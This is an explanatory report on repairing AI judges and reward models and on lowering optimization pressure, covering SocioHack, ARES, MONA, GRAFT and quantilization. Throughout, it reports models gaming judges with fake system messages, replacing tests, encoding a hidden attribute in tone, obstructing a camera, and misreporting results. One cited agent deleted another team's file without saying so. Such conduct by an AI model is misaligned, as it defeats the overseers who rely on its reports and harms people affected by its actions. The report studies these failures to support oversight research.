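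These last two objections don't apply to Yudkowsky's original Last Judge, who is a real person. But a real person has other weaknesses, such as limited time and a limited understanding of what they are looking at. A veto that depends on both a real person and an extrapolated one would avoid some of the problems of each, but it wouldn't catch a mistake they both make.

Cederborg isn't against having a final veto. He compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful to a careful driver and dangerous to one who believes it makes crashes harmless. Even a veto that stops 80% of bad designs increases the danger if it leads designers to submit more than five times as many of them.

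## What happened when judges were repaired

In 2026, several researchers and at least one practitioner repaired a judge or a set of rules and measured the effect. Some repairs barely slowed exploitation, while others removed most of the failures the researchers knew how to find. These results are stronger evidence about the city's panel when the repaired judge was given a held-out test and subjected to a fresh search.

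### Patching rules while the search continues

SocioHack is the simulation in which Liu and colleagues trained a model to score well under real regulations without their later amendments. Of its 72 settings, 32 use real regulations. Another 20 use invented regulations with planted loopholes, which a language model wrote and people refined. The last 20 move those invented regulations into fictional worlds.

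Each setting has a text of the rules, a list of outcomes that earn or lose points, and a set of actions and consequences that the model can't see. In the airline setting, for example, a traveller earns points for saving money on fares and for reaching the destination, and the airline can punish anyone who breaks its terms. Every round of training follows the same steps:

1. The model reads the rules, the list of points and the patches, which are rules added in earlier rounds. It then writes several strategies.
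2. A second language model acts as a simulator. It translates each strategy into actions, works out their consequences and adds up the points.
3. A strategy that breaks a patch gets no reward. One that complies gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for ranking well against the others in its group.
4. Training makes strategies like the better-rewarded ones more probable.
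5. A language model writes a new patch for each loophole that worked, and the next round starts with a longer rulebook.

After ten rounds, the model's strategies had matched 61.25% of the real amendments, and about 91% of the strategies matched at least one. Liu and colleagues hid the amendments from the model, so the amendments are an independent check on whether it was finding real loopholes. But the model may have read about some of these well-known regulations before the experiment.

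Most of these loopholes were easy to find from the start. When the untrained model wrote the same number of strategies in one go, without seeing any patches, it matched 53.75% of the amendments. When it saw the growing list of patches, still without training, it matched only 42.81%. So the patches didn't help the search by themselves, but a model that was also being trained kept finding new loopholes as the patches accumulated.

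Liu and colleagues then extended five of the settings from 10 rounds to 100.

| Setting | Distinct loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Real amendments matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| US federal purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |

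Scores peaked within the first dozen rounds in three settings and by round 50 in every setting, but the model kept finding new loopholes through round 100, for a total of 219.

The early peaks are partly good news for repair, because the later loopholes earned less. In four of the five settings, no strategy in the final round passed. That may mean the patches had blocked everything the model was writing, or only that nothing beat the earlier best score.

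Training still rewarded the model for finding small loopholes because its reward depended on complying with the patches and outranking the other strategies in the group. Even a strategy that scored very few points could get most of the available reward if the others scored fewer.

Many patches blocked an exploit's wording but left its mechanism in place. In the drug-patent and credit-card settings, later strategies kept the structure of earlier ones but reworded it to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that restricted whatever was visibly earning points rather than the underlying method. In the water case, a patch forbidding "diverting water to monitored streets" might only lead the AI to propose "demand-based balancing" that still leaves the unmonitored streets dry.

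Some patches did address the mechanism. The first patch in the drug-patent setting stopped patent holders from obtaining several 30-month delays against the same generic drug, as the US Congress had done in 2003. The next patches limited payments that keep competitors off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled reforms that Congress had still not passed in 2026. A loop like this could therefore help find weaknesses in a rulebook before it is adopted, even if it can't find them all.

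Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many of the real loopholes the model eventually found. Making the model's writing less varied worked slightly better, reducing the average share of amendments matched from 70% to 57% in three settings.

These repairs changed only the text of the rules, not the evaluator. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to exploit the simulator. The model couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, so it was probably exploiting the rules. The experiment is therefore most relevant to fixing loopholes in an approved text, as when a city amends its water rules after every bad drought. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the city retrained the panel that approves those rules.

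A model searched the patched rules for loopholes at length, adapting to the rules as it went. But a language model wrote the patches, and experienced lawyers with time to study each loophole might have written better ones.

### Blocking one exploit of a judge

Lyu and colleagues made a cleaner repair to a judge in four of their training runs. They repeated earlier runs on hard maths problems, each from the same starting model. The only change was a simple program that rejected every answer using one particular pattern. The judge decided everything else as before, so the repair completely removed one blind spot and left the others in place.

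In two of the runs, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often didn't change which pattern the model exploited first, because the model had been exploiting a different one. Someone who had audited only the judge would probably have blocked the most accepted pattern first.

In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first. With one judge, the model moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, meaning the remaining pattern that would initially earn the most undeserved reward. With the other judge, imitating a system message had the next-highest exposure, but the model learned to claim authority instead, which ranked third. That judge accepted fake system messages on 30% of problems, compared with 26% for the model's ordinary answers, so the model gained little by using them.

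Lyu and colleagues' predictions, recorded before training, were therefore right in three of the four runs. Predictions based only on how often the judge accepted each pattern were wrong in all four. This supports using exposure to decide what to repair next, although four runs is a very small sample.

Blocking the first exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. The researchers tested the model every 10 steps, so 10 was the smallest delay they could have measured. A city that fixed one blind spot in its panel might also gain little time if the proposer was already producing other drafts that the panel wrongly approved.

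The runs are a somewhat harsh test of repair because the researchers planted 14 patterns and blocked only one. Blocking the few patterns with substantial exposure might have prevented exploitation altogether. The test was easy in another respect, because each run began with a model that had not yet learned to exploit the judge. A proposer that had already learned one exploit might have found the next one faster, or it might have taken longer to abandon the old one after it stopped working.

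### Six attempts to improve a rubric

Rewriting a judge's instructions takes less work than training a new judge, and is probably what most developers would try first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes doing this for a language model that rated software projects from 1 to 5. Wahi, an AI research engineer, compared the model's ratings with reference scores for 54 projects and tried to increase the share that matched exactly.

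Some of the judge's mistakes looked easy to fix. For example, it gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the same service 1. In the third round, Wahi tried a rule that limits the score of any project with such a leak.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Projects matched (of 54) | Average error |
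|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limit for one kind of memory leak | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to check its reasoning | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

The first four changes made essentially no difference. The results differ by at most two projects, and repeating an unchanged test in Wahi's work typically moved the result by up to one. The score limits may have fixed the particular mistakes they targeted, which overall agreement can't show, but they didn't make the judge better in general.

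The sixth change reordered the judge's output without changing the scoring rubric. The judge had been writing a score and then the reasons for it. Wahi made it write the reasons first, and exact matches rose from 23 projects to 28. He thinks this worked because a judge can underweight or ignore an instruction, but it can't begin with a score if the required format puts the score last. That explanation is plausible, and the change is worth trying because it takes little effort. But the new judge exactly matched only three more projects than the original judge, so the improvement needs confirmation elsewhere.

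With the final instructions, the judge matched 80% of the scores on the 15 projects that Wahi used for tuning, but only 51.9% across all 54. If the 54 include the same 15, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A drop like this would be expected if the repair fit the tuning examples too closely.

The reference scores may also have contributed to the fall. Senior engineers had scored the 15 tuning projects, but a language model produced the reference scores for the other 39, so some of the judge's apparent errors on those 39 could be errors in the reference scores. Wahi's team had adjusted that model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Wahi acknowledges this problem, and also that the paper relied on an AI judge for most of its reference scores while warning against trusting AI judges.

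A repair can also improve a judge's measured accuracy by stopping it from rating anything. In an early version of Wahi's system, a second language model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept whichever version had the lowest average error. At one point the second model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without any ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Human scores were closer to 3 than to the original judge's many 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore kept the placeholder, and a person eventually noticed the problem.

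Asking another model to review each change before adopting it helps only somewhat. Wahi's later system did this for the instructions of agents that reviewed contracts and other documents. Over about 50 rounds, the reviewing model approved six changes that lowered measured performance, one of which cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system tested every change after making it, so it was able to reverse all six. A city should also test a repaired panel, however sensible the repair sounds.

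Nobody trained a model against the judge from the six rounds, so the 51.9% measures only its accuracy on ordinary projects. Another of Wahi's examples suggests that a judge could do much worse when something is optimized against it. An optimizer rewrote a document-checking agent's instructions so that its explanations used wording that a different judge tended to accept. The share of explanations that this judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

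All of this comes from one practitioner's account of single runs on one family of models, in systems that outsiders can't inspect. It is useful as a description of how repairs go wrong in practice, but not for estimating how often they do.

### Repairing the judge and the model together

The most encouraging results come from repairing the judge, then using it to retrain the model. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small language model and the reward model that scored its answers. It focused particularly on failures the two shared, where the language model gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly. Training with the unrepaired reward model can't correct such a failure, because it rewards the harmful answer.

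A third model, the attacker, searched for these failures. It built each request from a harmful topic, an assumed identity, a task and a way of making the request seem legitimate. In one example, someone claiming to be a forensics expert asks for detailed instructions for faking a video, supposedly to educate a jury. The attacker also wrote a harmful answer and a safe one. A separate language model judged whether the small model's own answer was harmful, and the researchers checked whether the reward model had been fooled.

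Parts of a request that had led to a failure became more likely to appear in later requests, so the search concentrated on weak areas. Liang and colleagues then trained the reward model on the cases that had fooled it, mixed with general examples and harmless requests that looked dangerous. Finally, they used the repaired reward model to train the language model.

ARES used about 4,000 examples of its own. The baseline applied the same two-stage repair with 10,800 general safety examples. The first four rows give the share of answers that a language model rated completely safe.

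| Test | Before safety repair | Repair with general examples | Repair with ARES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RedTeam | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |

These test sets came from other researchers, so the improvement wasn't limited to requests the attacker had written. The model's scores on general knowledge and maths were no lower after the repair than before.

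The reward model also improved on outside tests, which are more direct evidence about the effect of repairing a judge. On difficult requests that a model should refuse, it preferred the right answer 94.8% of the time, up from 78.7%. On harmless requests that a model should answer, its accuracy fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%. At least on these tests, the repair removed many more failures than it introduced.

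Repairing the judge seems to have helped a good deal. When Liang and colleagues trained only the language model on 3,000 of their examples and left the reward model unchanged, safety on HarmBench reached 86%. When they repaired both, it reached 91% with only 2,000 examples. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it fits the idea that a judge that misses some failures limits what training can fix.

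When they searched again after the repair, 4.3% of attempts exposed a failure, down from 63.5% in the first search. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would now need about 23 on average to find a failure, compared with fewer than two before. Even then, an attacker who made 69 attempts would still have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Liang and colleagues think most of the remaining failures are ambiguous cases, and that eliminating these failures would make the model refuse too many reasonable requests. In one of their experiments, leaving harmless requests out of the training mixture raised safety on StrongReject from 97% to 99%, but nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, from 10% to 19%. For the water panel, this suggests training on sound clauses that mention schedules, as well as on clauses that use schedules to conceal a power.

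Of these experiments, ARES comes closest to testing a repaired judge properly. It used outside cases, trained a model against the repaired judge and searched for failures again. But that training took only about an hour and a half, and the judges in Wang's experiments often got much worse over a longer run. The second search also seems to have used the same kind of attack as the first. Liang and colleagues say their method covers single text requests and isn't meant to stop specialised attacks, such as strings of odd characters added to a request.

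The language model that judged harmfulness during the search also rated most of the final answers, so any blind spot it had could have gone unnoticed. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them, so it was probably reliable for this purpose. But while people can usually recognise instructions for making a weapon, it is much harder to recognise a water rule that will give an AI new powers three years later. The city would need someone who could do that before it could train the panel on such cases.

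Liang and colleagues describe earlier methods that update only part of the system, either training the language model on newly discovered attacks or strengthening the reward model, but not both. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, accuracy held up although only the solver and critic were learning. This suggests that the judge may not need continual retraining if another part of the system can adapt.

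### Why the newest models cheat less

The largest recent improvement may have come from AI developers' own training. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and it covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

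Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's new Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8.0% of the time, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reported rate, at 62.8%. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time.

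Results from a few months earlier were worse. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a UK government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The tasks were different, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't give a rate of improvement. But some of the most capable models now have the lowest cheating rates, which makes it hard to argue that cheating must increase as models become more capable.

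It isn't clear how much of this progress came from better judges. A developer could reduce cheating by repairing its graders, by removing tasks that reward shortcuts, or by training the model to report problems honestly. Gray Swan measures the behaviour of the finished model, so it can't separate these causes. The results fit the hopeful view of repair, but they don't test a repaired judge directly.

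Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, which makes them a reasonable held-out test of the models. But the test does not involve a fresh search for exploits, because no model was trained against these scenarios, so none could learn which kinds of cheating went unnoticed. A model that rarely cheats on its first attempt at a task might cheat more after thousands of training rounds that rewarded cheating.

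A low rate could also mean that a model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts a model to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

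On a broader set of tasks that peralice's group was still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Gray Swan's figures for the two models are equal to each other, so the choice of scenarios matters. Some of the cheating was easy to miss. When the automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, peralice first suspected a bug in the grader because the model's account of its work seemed honest. But the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it was using.

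These experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the conclusions very tentative. Still, it is encouraging that Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the line about testing. The fall from 57% to 34% is probably a fairer estimate of the improvement on that task than the fall to 7%, though the model may have suspected a test in the unlabelled version too.

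## Lowering the pressure on the judge

After the ARES repair, about one attack in 23 still exposed a failure. Developers who can't find the remaining blind spots can at least reduce the optimization pressure on them, either by choosing less greedily among the AI's drafts or by changing what the AI learns from the judge's verdicts.

### Sampling from the better drafts

Suppose the city trusts a source of drafts, such as a model that imitates the rulebooks of experienced engineers. Few of these drafts are excellent, but very few are disastrous. The panel could score many of them, and the city could pick one at random from the top 1% instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

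Jessica Taylor proposed this method, *quantilization*, in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If it always took the most profitable strategy, it might cause a crash. If it instead picked at random from the best 1% of ordinary traders' strategies, it would probably do what a good trader does.

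The method comes with a guarantee. Let p(x) be the probability that the trusted source produces draft x, and let q be the fraction of drafts that the city keeps. Sampling from that fraction gives each draft in it a probability of p(x)/q and every other draft a probability of zero. If c(x) is the harm that draft x would do, and is never negative, the expected harm is

Σ (over the top q) c(x) · p(x)/q ≤ (1/q) · Σ (over all x) c(x) · p(x).

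The last sum is the expected harm from a draft taken straight from the trusted source, so quantilization multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. This bound holds without anyone knowing which drafts are harmful, even if the panel mistakenly favours the worst ones.

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100, so if one trusted draft in 100,000 would ruin the water system, the chance of adopting such a draft is at most one in 1,000. But taking the highest-scoring of a million trusted drafts would almost certainly mean adopting a ruinous one if the panel overrated such drafts.

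The loss in quality can be small. Under the earlier assumptions about the optimizer's curse, where errors vary as much as true value, a draft from the top 1% has an expected true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

But the choice of q matters a great deal. The earlier judge, for example, is exactly right about 99% of drafts but gives top scores to the other 1%, which are worth −5.

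| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a bad draft | Expected true value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 100% | −5.0 |
| 0.02 | 50% | −1.2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.7 |
| 1 (no selection) | 1% | −0.05 |

At q = 0.01, the city samples only from the blind spot. Keeping 10% works fairly well, but the city would have to guess that figure, because it doesn't know how large the blind spot is. The bound also applies to each decision separately. At a risk of one in 1,000 per decision, a city that made a new choice every week for ten years would have about a 41% chance of at least one ruinous choice.

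A city can get a similar guarantee by drawing only 100 drafts from the trusted source and adopting the one the judge rates highest. A ruinous draft can be adopted only if it is among those 100, so the risk again rises by a factor of at most 100.

Turner and Baker, who criticised AIs that aim for a high grade, asked which distribution to trust and whether any threshold would work. Treating all possible texts as equally likely would not work, because if one page in 10^30 contains workable rules, q must be around 10^-30 to find them, and the bound then allows expected harm to rise by a factor of 10^30.

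Engineers' drafts are a much better starting point, but they limit what the AI can achieve. At q = 0.01, it will almost never produce a rulebook that engineers would write once in a billion attempts, however good that rulebook is. One critic compared a quantilizer to a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in about log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 0.01, and concluded that the idea had failed. That verdict seems too harsh for a city that would be happy with the best 1% of its engineers' work. A more practical concern is that the guarantee is relative to the imitation model's drafts, which may contain mistakes that real engineers wouldn't make.

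### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

During training, developers more often use a penalty for changing the model too much. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, training from human feedback typically maximises

expected reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The reference is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the logarithm of how many times as likely each output has become, averaged over the trained model's outputs. A larger β makes the penalty stronger.

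*GARDO* (2025), which applies such penalties to image generators, gives the best policy under this objective, in which each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write an honest draft and a misleading one, and the panel scores the misleading one 2 points higher. With β = 1, the misleading draft becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the honest one. If it had started out 1,000 times less likely, it would need a lead of about 6.9 points to become equally likely. The penalty therefore works best against outputs the reference model would rarely produce, and does little about a misleading draft that the model might easily have written.

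The penalty also limits only an average. Suppose one reference draft in a million is ruinous, and training raises its share to one in 100 while leaving the proportions among the other drafts unchanged. The KL divergence is only about 0.08. Sampling from the top 1% has a much larger divergence, 4.6, but can't make the ruinous draft more common than one in 10,000. If scores run from 0 to 1, though, the best policy under the penalty can't make any draft more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. A β of about 0.22 limits the increase to a factor of roughly 100, the same as sampling from the top 1%.

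Recent tests of the penalty have given conflicting results. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small models on school maths problems. In some runs a 1.5-billion-parameter judge compared each answer with the correct one, and in others a simple program did. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems.

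| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | Reference penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

With the AI judge and no penalty, models produced excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags. The penalty helped the larger model recover but helped the smaller one only slightly. When the reward was reliable, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points.

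The last column shows the method Ackermann and colleagues prefer, which discourages training from settling where a small change to the model would sharply change its reward. They argue that exploits often occur at such points, as when a wrong answer scores well only in one peculiar format. They also warn that the method could favour a broad region where the judge is consistently wrong. A panel might be wrong in this way if it trusts every clause with a dull heading.

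Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that the reference penalty did not prevent reward hacking. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to follow general instructions, using a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first. They tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and based on a stronger judge's ratings, reward hacking was similar with every weight and with no penalty. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the disagreement with confidence. A heavy enough penalty would presumably stop the hacking by keeping the model from changing, but it would also stop the model from learning the task.

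### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The methods so far limit how far the AI moves from a starting point, while MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) restricts how far ahead training encourages the AI to plan. It addresses multi-step exploits, in which an early action makes a later evaluation easier to game.

Suppose the water AI first decides where to put pressure sensors and then runs the pumps, with a reward for good readings. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first decision with the rewards that follow it, so the AI can learn to put all the sensors next to the pumps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. For step i, the two objectives are

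ordinary training: rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

Here r is the reward from the environment, γ is a discount on later rewards, and a is the overseer's forecast. Under MONA, the engineers reward a sensor plan if they think it will help the city. They don't have to recognise that putting every sensor in one place is a trick, because such a plan earns nothing extra unless it looks useful to them.

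Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward if the tests were correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had held out.

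In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but treated the same figures as a cause for concern when the applicant was English. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

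The monitor probably didn't cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone.

The third setting was a simple grid where an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a block going in. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without the agent obstructing the camera.

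For the water panel, MONA's main weakness is that it doesn't stop single-step exploits. A draft with a hidden power in clause 31 needs only one vote, and the proposer still has an incentive to make it look good. MONA would help more against a slower strategy. For example, if the panel learns from experience, a proposer could submit harmless clauses under dull headings for months, then hide a power in one once the panel had stopped reading them closely. MONA wouldn't reward the early clauses for making the later trick possible.

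The overseer's forecast must not depend on what actually happens. In the loan setting, the researchers also based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The exploit returned because the model learned to influence the frozen copy. A city that rewarded sensor plans for good results in a water simulator could have the same problem, although the simulator would still be useful for checking a finished plan.

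Training with MONA also misses strategies that are good for reasons the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Training that rewarded only moves the experts thought promising would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think monitoring and fixing exploits is still adequate for those. They expect MONA to be more valuable when people can no longer detect the exploits.

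Building the forecasts may be difficult too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the grid experiment with forecasts from a trained model, and the agents learned the task poorly. Those runs were shorter than the original runs, which lasted about a million steps, so longer training might improve the agents' performance or bring the exploit back.

### Confining what the model learns from cheating

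MONA's developers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the exploits that survive are the ones the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use such a monitor without penalising what it catches. The method, GRAFT, adapts a technique that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced for confining a capability to one part of a network.

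GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters, one to keep and one to remove later. Training then works as follows:

1. The model answers with both sets switched on, and each answer earns its usual reward.
2. If the monitor flags an answer as cheating, training changes only the removable set.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag the answer, training changes both sets.
4. Alongside this, the model practises on tasks where it can't cheat, using only the set it will keep.
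5. After training, the developers delete the removable set.

The monitor decides which parameters change but never affects the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it.

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned a solution and the code to test it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the replaced tests.

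When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped replacing tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. Someone relying on the monitor would have thought it had stopped cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers during training, but it hardly cheated after the researchers deleted the removable set. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, in a version where cheating was impossible. Confining the updates mattered, because when the researchers updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

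A much smaller model showed the same pattern in six simple environments. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a faulty reward gave extra points for "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". Penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, the model cheated less with GRAFT than with the other methods, though here the researchers also used some penalties when training the part they would keep.

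They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When told to cheat, the GRAFT version cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on roughly 30%. Without that instruction, most methods produced little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each result came from a single training run.

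Part of the explanation may be the effect seen in the maths experiments, where an exploit gained less influence when other answers also earned high rewards. A model that already gets full reward by replacing the test gains little from discovering another way to cheat. This can't explain the results with recordings, because training doesn't change what they contain. The removable set may also learn something general about cheating that applies to the undetected kinds, but Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence for that.

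GRAFT can fail if the undetected cheating has little in common with what the monitor flags. In the city's case, a monitor that detects suspicious schedules might help remove a habit of hiding powers in schedules but not a habit of hiding them in committees. GRAFT can also remove useful skills along with the cheating, and it often did worse on the intended task than penalties did. If every answer during training is a cheat, the model never produces the honest behaviour that training is meant to reinforce.

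The evidence in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is limited, as the paper acknowledges, to small models and simple monitors. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models of at most 8 billion parameters, did not use language models as monitors, and chose settings where penalties were known to fail. The post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to do without labelled examples of cheating. The attempt suppressed about 63% of the cheating, so even an imperfect monitor seems useful.

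The city could sample from the top 1% of any proposer's drafts, as long as it can collect them. It would need the developer's help to use GRAFT, because GRAFT requires control over the proposer's training.

### An AI that doesn't aim at approval

Turner, who later co-advised the GRAFT project, thinks developers should avoid building an AI whose goal is a high grade. In a 2022 follow-up to the essay with Baker, he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge able to withstand an equally capable AI, and about 90% confident even if the judge were moderately smarter than the AI. He considered the problem manageable when an AI chooses among only a few actions, but not when an action can be several paragraphs of text, which gives the AI far fewer options than a forty-page rulebook does.

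Turner's alternative is an AI that cares about the thing the judge is supposed to measure. He imagines two people obsessed with diamonds, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. Given superhuman intelligence, both would still make diamonds. An AI that wants a judge to believe it has made diamonds might make none. Turner thinks that wanting to convince the judge is a different goal from wanting to make diamonds, and that making the judge more accurate doesn't turn one into the other.

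An AI like this can still evaluate plans. Turner returns to the schoolboy who actually cares about working hard. The boy's friends are talking about a video game, and he realises he will be thinking about it during maths. He asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away from the conversation. He compares a few options and chooses one that helps him learn. He never searches for the plan that would get the highest possible rating, even from himself, so he has no reason to look for mistakes in his own judgement.

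If the water AI cared about the city's supply in this way and noticed that clause 31 could be misused, it would have a reason to tell the panel. The panel would still need to catch honest mistakes, but the AI would no longer be trying to get past it.

One objection is that training such an AI still requires an evaluator. If that evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, the AI may come to care about the wrong thing. One commenter argued that this leaves both designs with much the same problem, because a capable AI with subtly wrong values will also push hard towards bad outcomes. Considering only two or three plans doesn't solve this, since something has to select them from all possible plans.

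Turner's answer depends on the difference between training an AI with a judge and making the AI want the judge's approval. Each reward in training changes the AI's habits, but the AI doesn't have to want the reward. A wrong verdict might give it a slightly bad habit. An AI that wants approval will keep looking for ways to fool the judge after training ends, and will get better at finding them as it becomes more capable. Developers who build that kind of AI have to give it the intended motive and also build a judge it can't fool, whereas Turner's approach requires only the right motive.

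This is a good reason to prefer Turner's kind of AI, but it doesn't make a weak judge safe to train with. The models in Wang's experiments learned to get wrong answers accepted, and there is no evidence that they wanted approval. Training can also produce a goal that is neither approval nor the intended one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

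The method that Højmark and colleagues applied to o3 could help developers tell whether their proposer cares about the water supply or about approval, which they can't tell from good grades alone.
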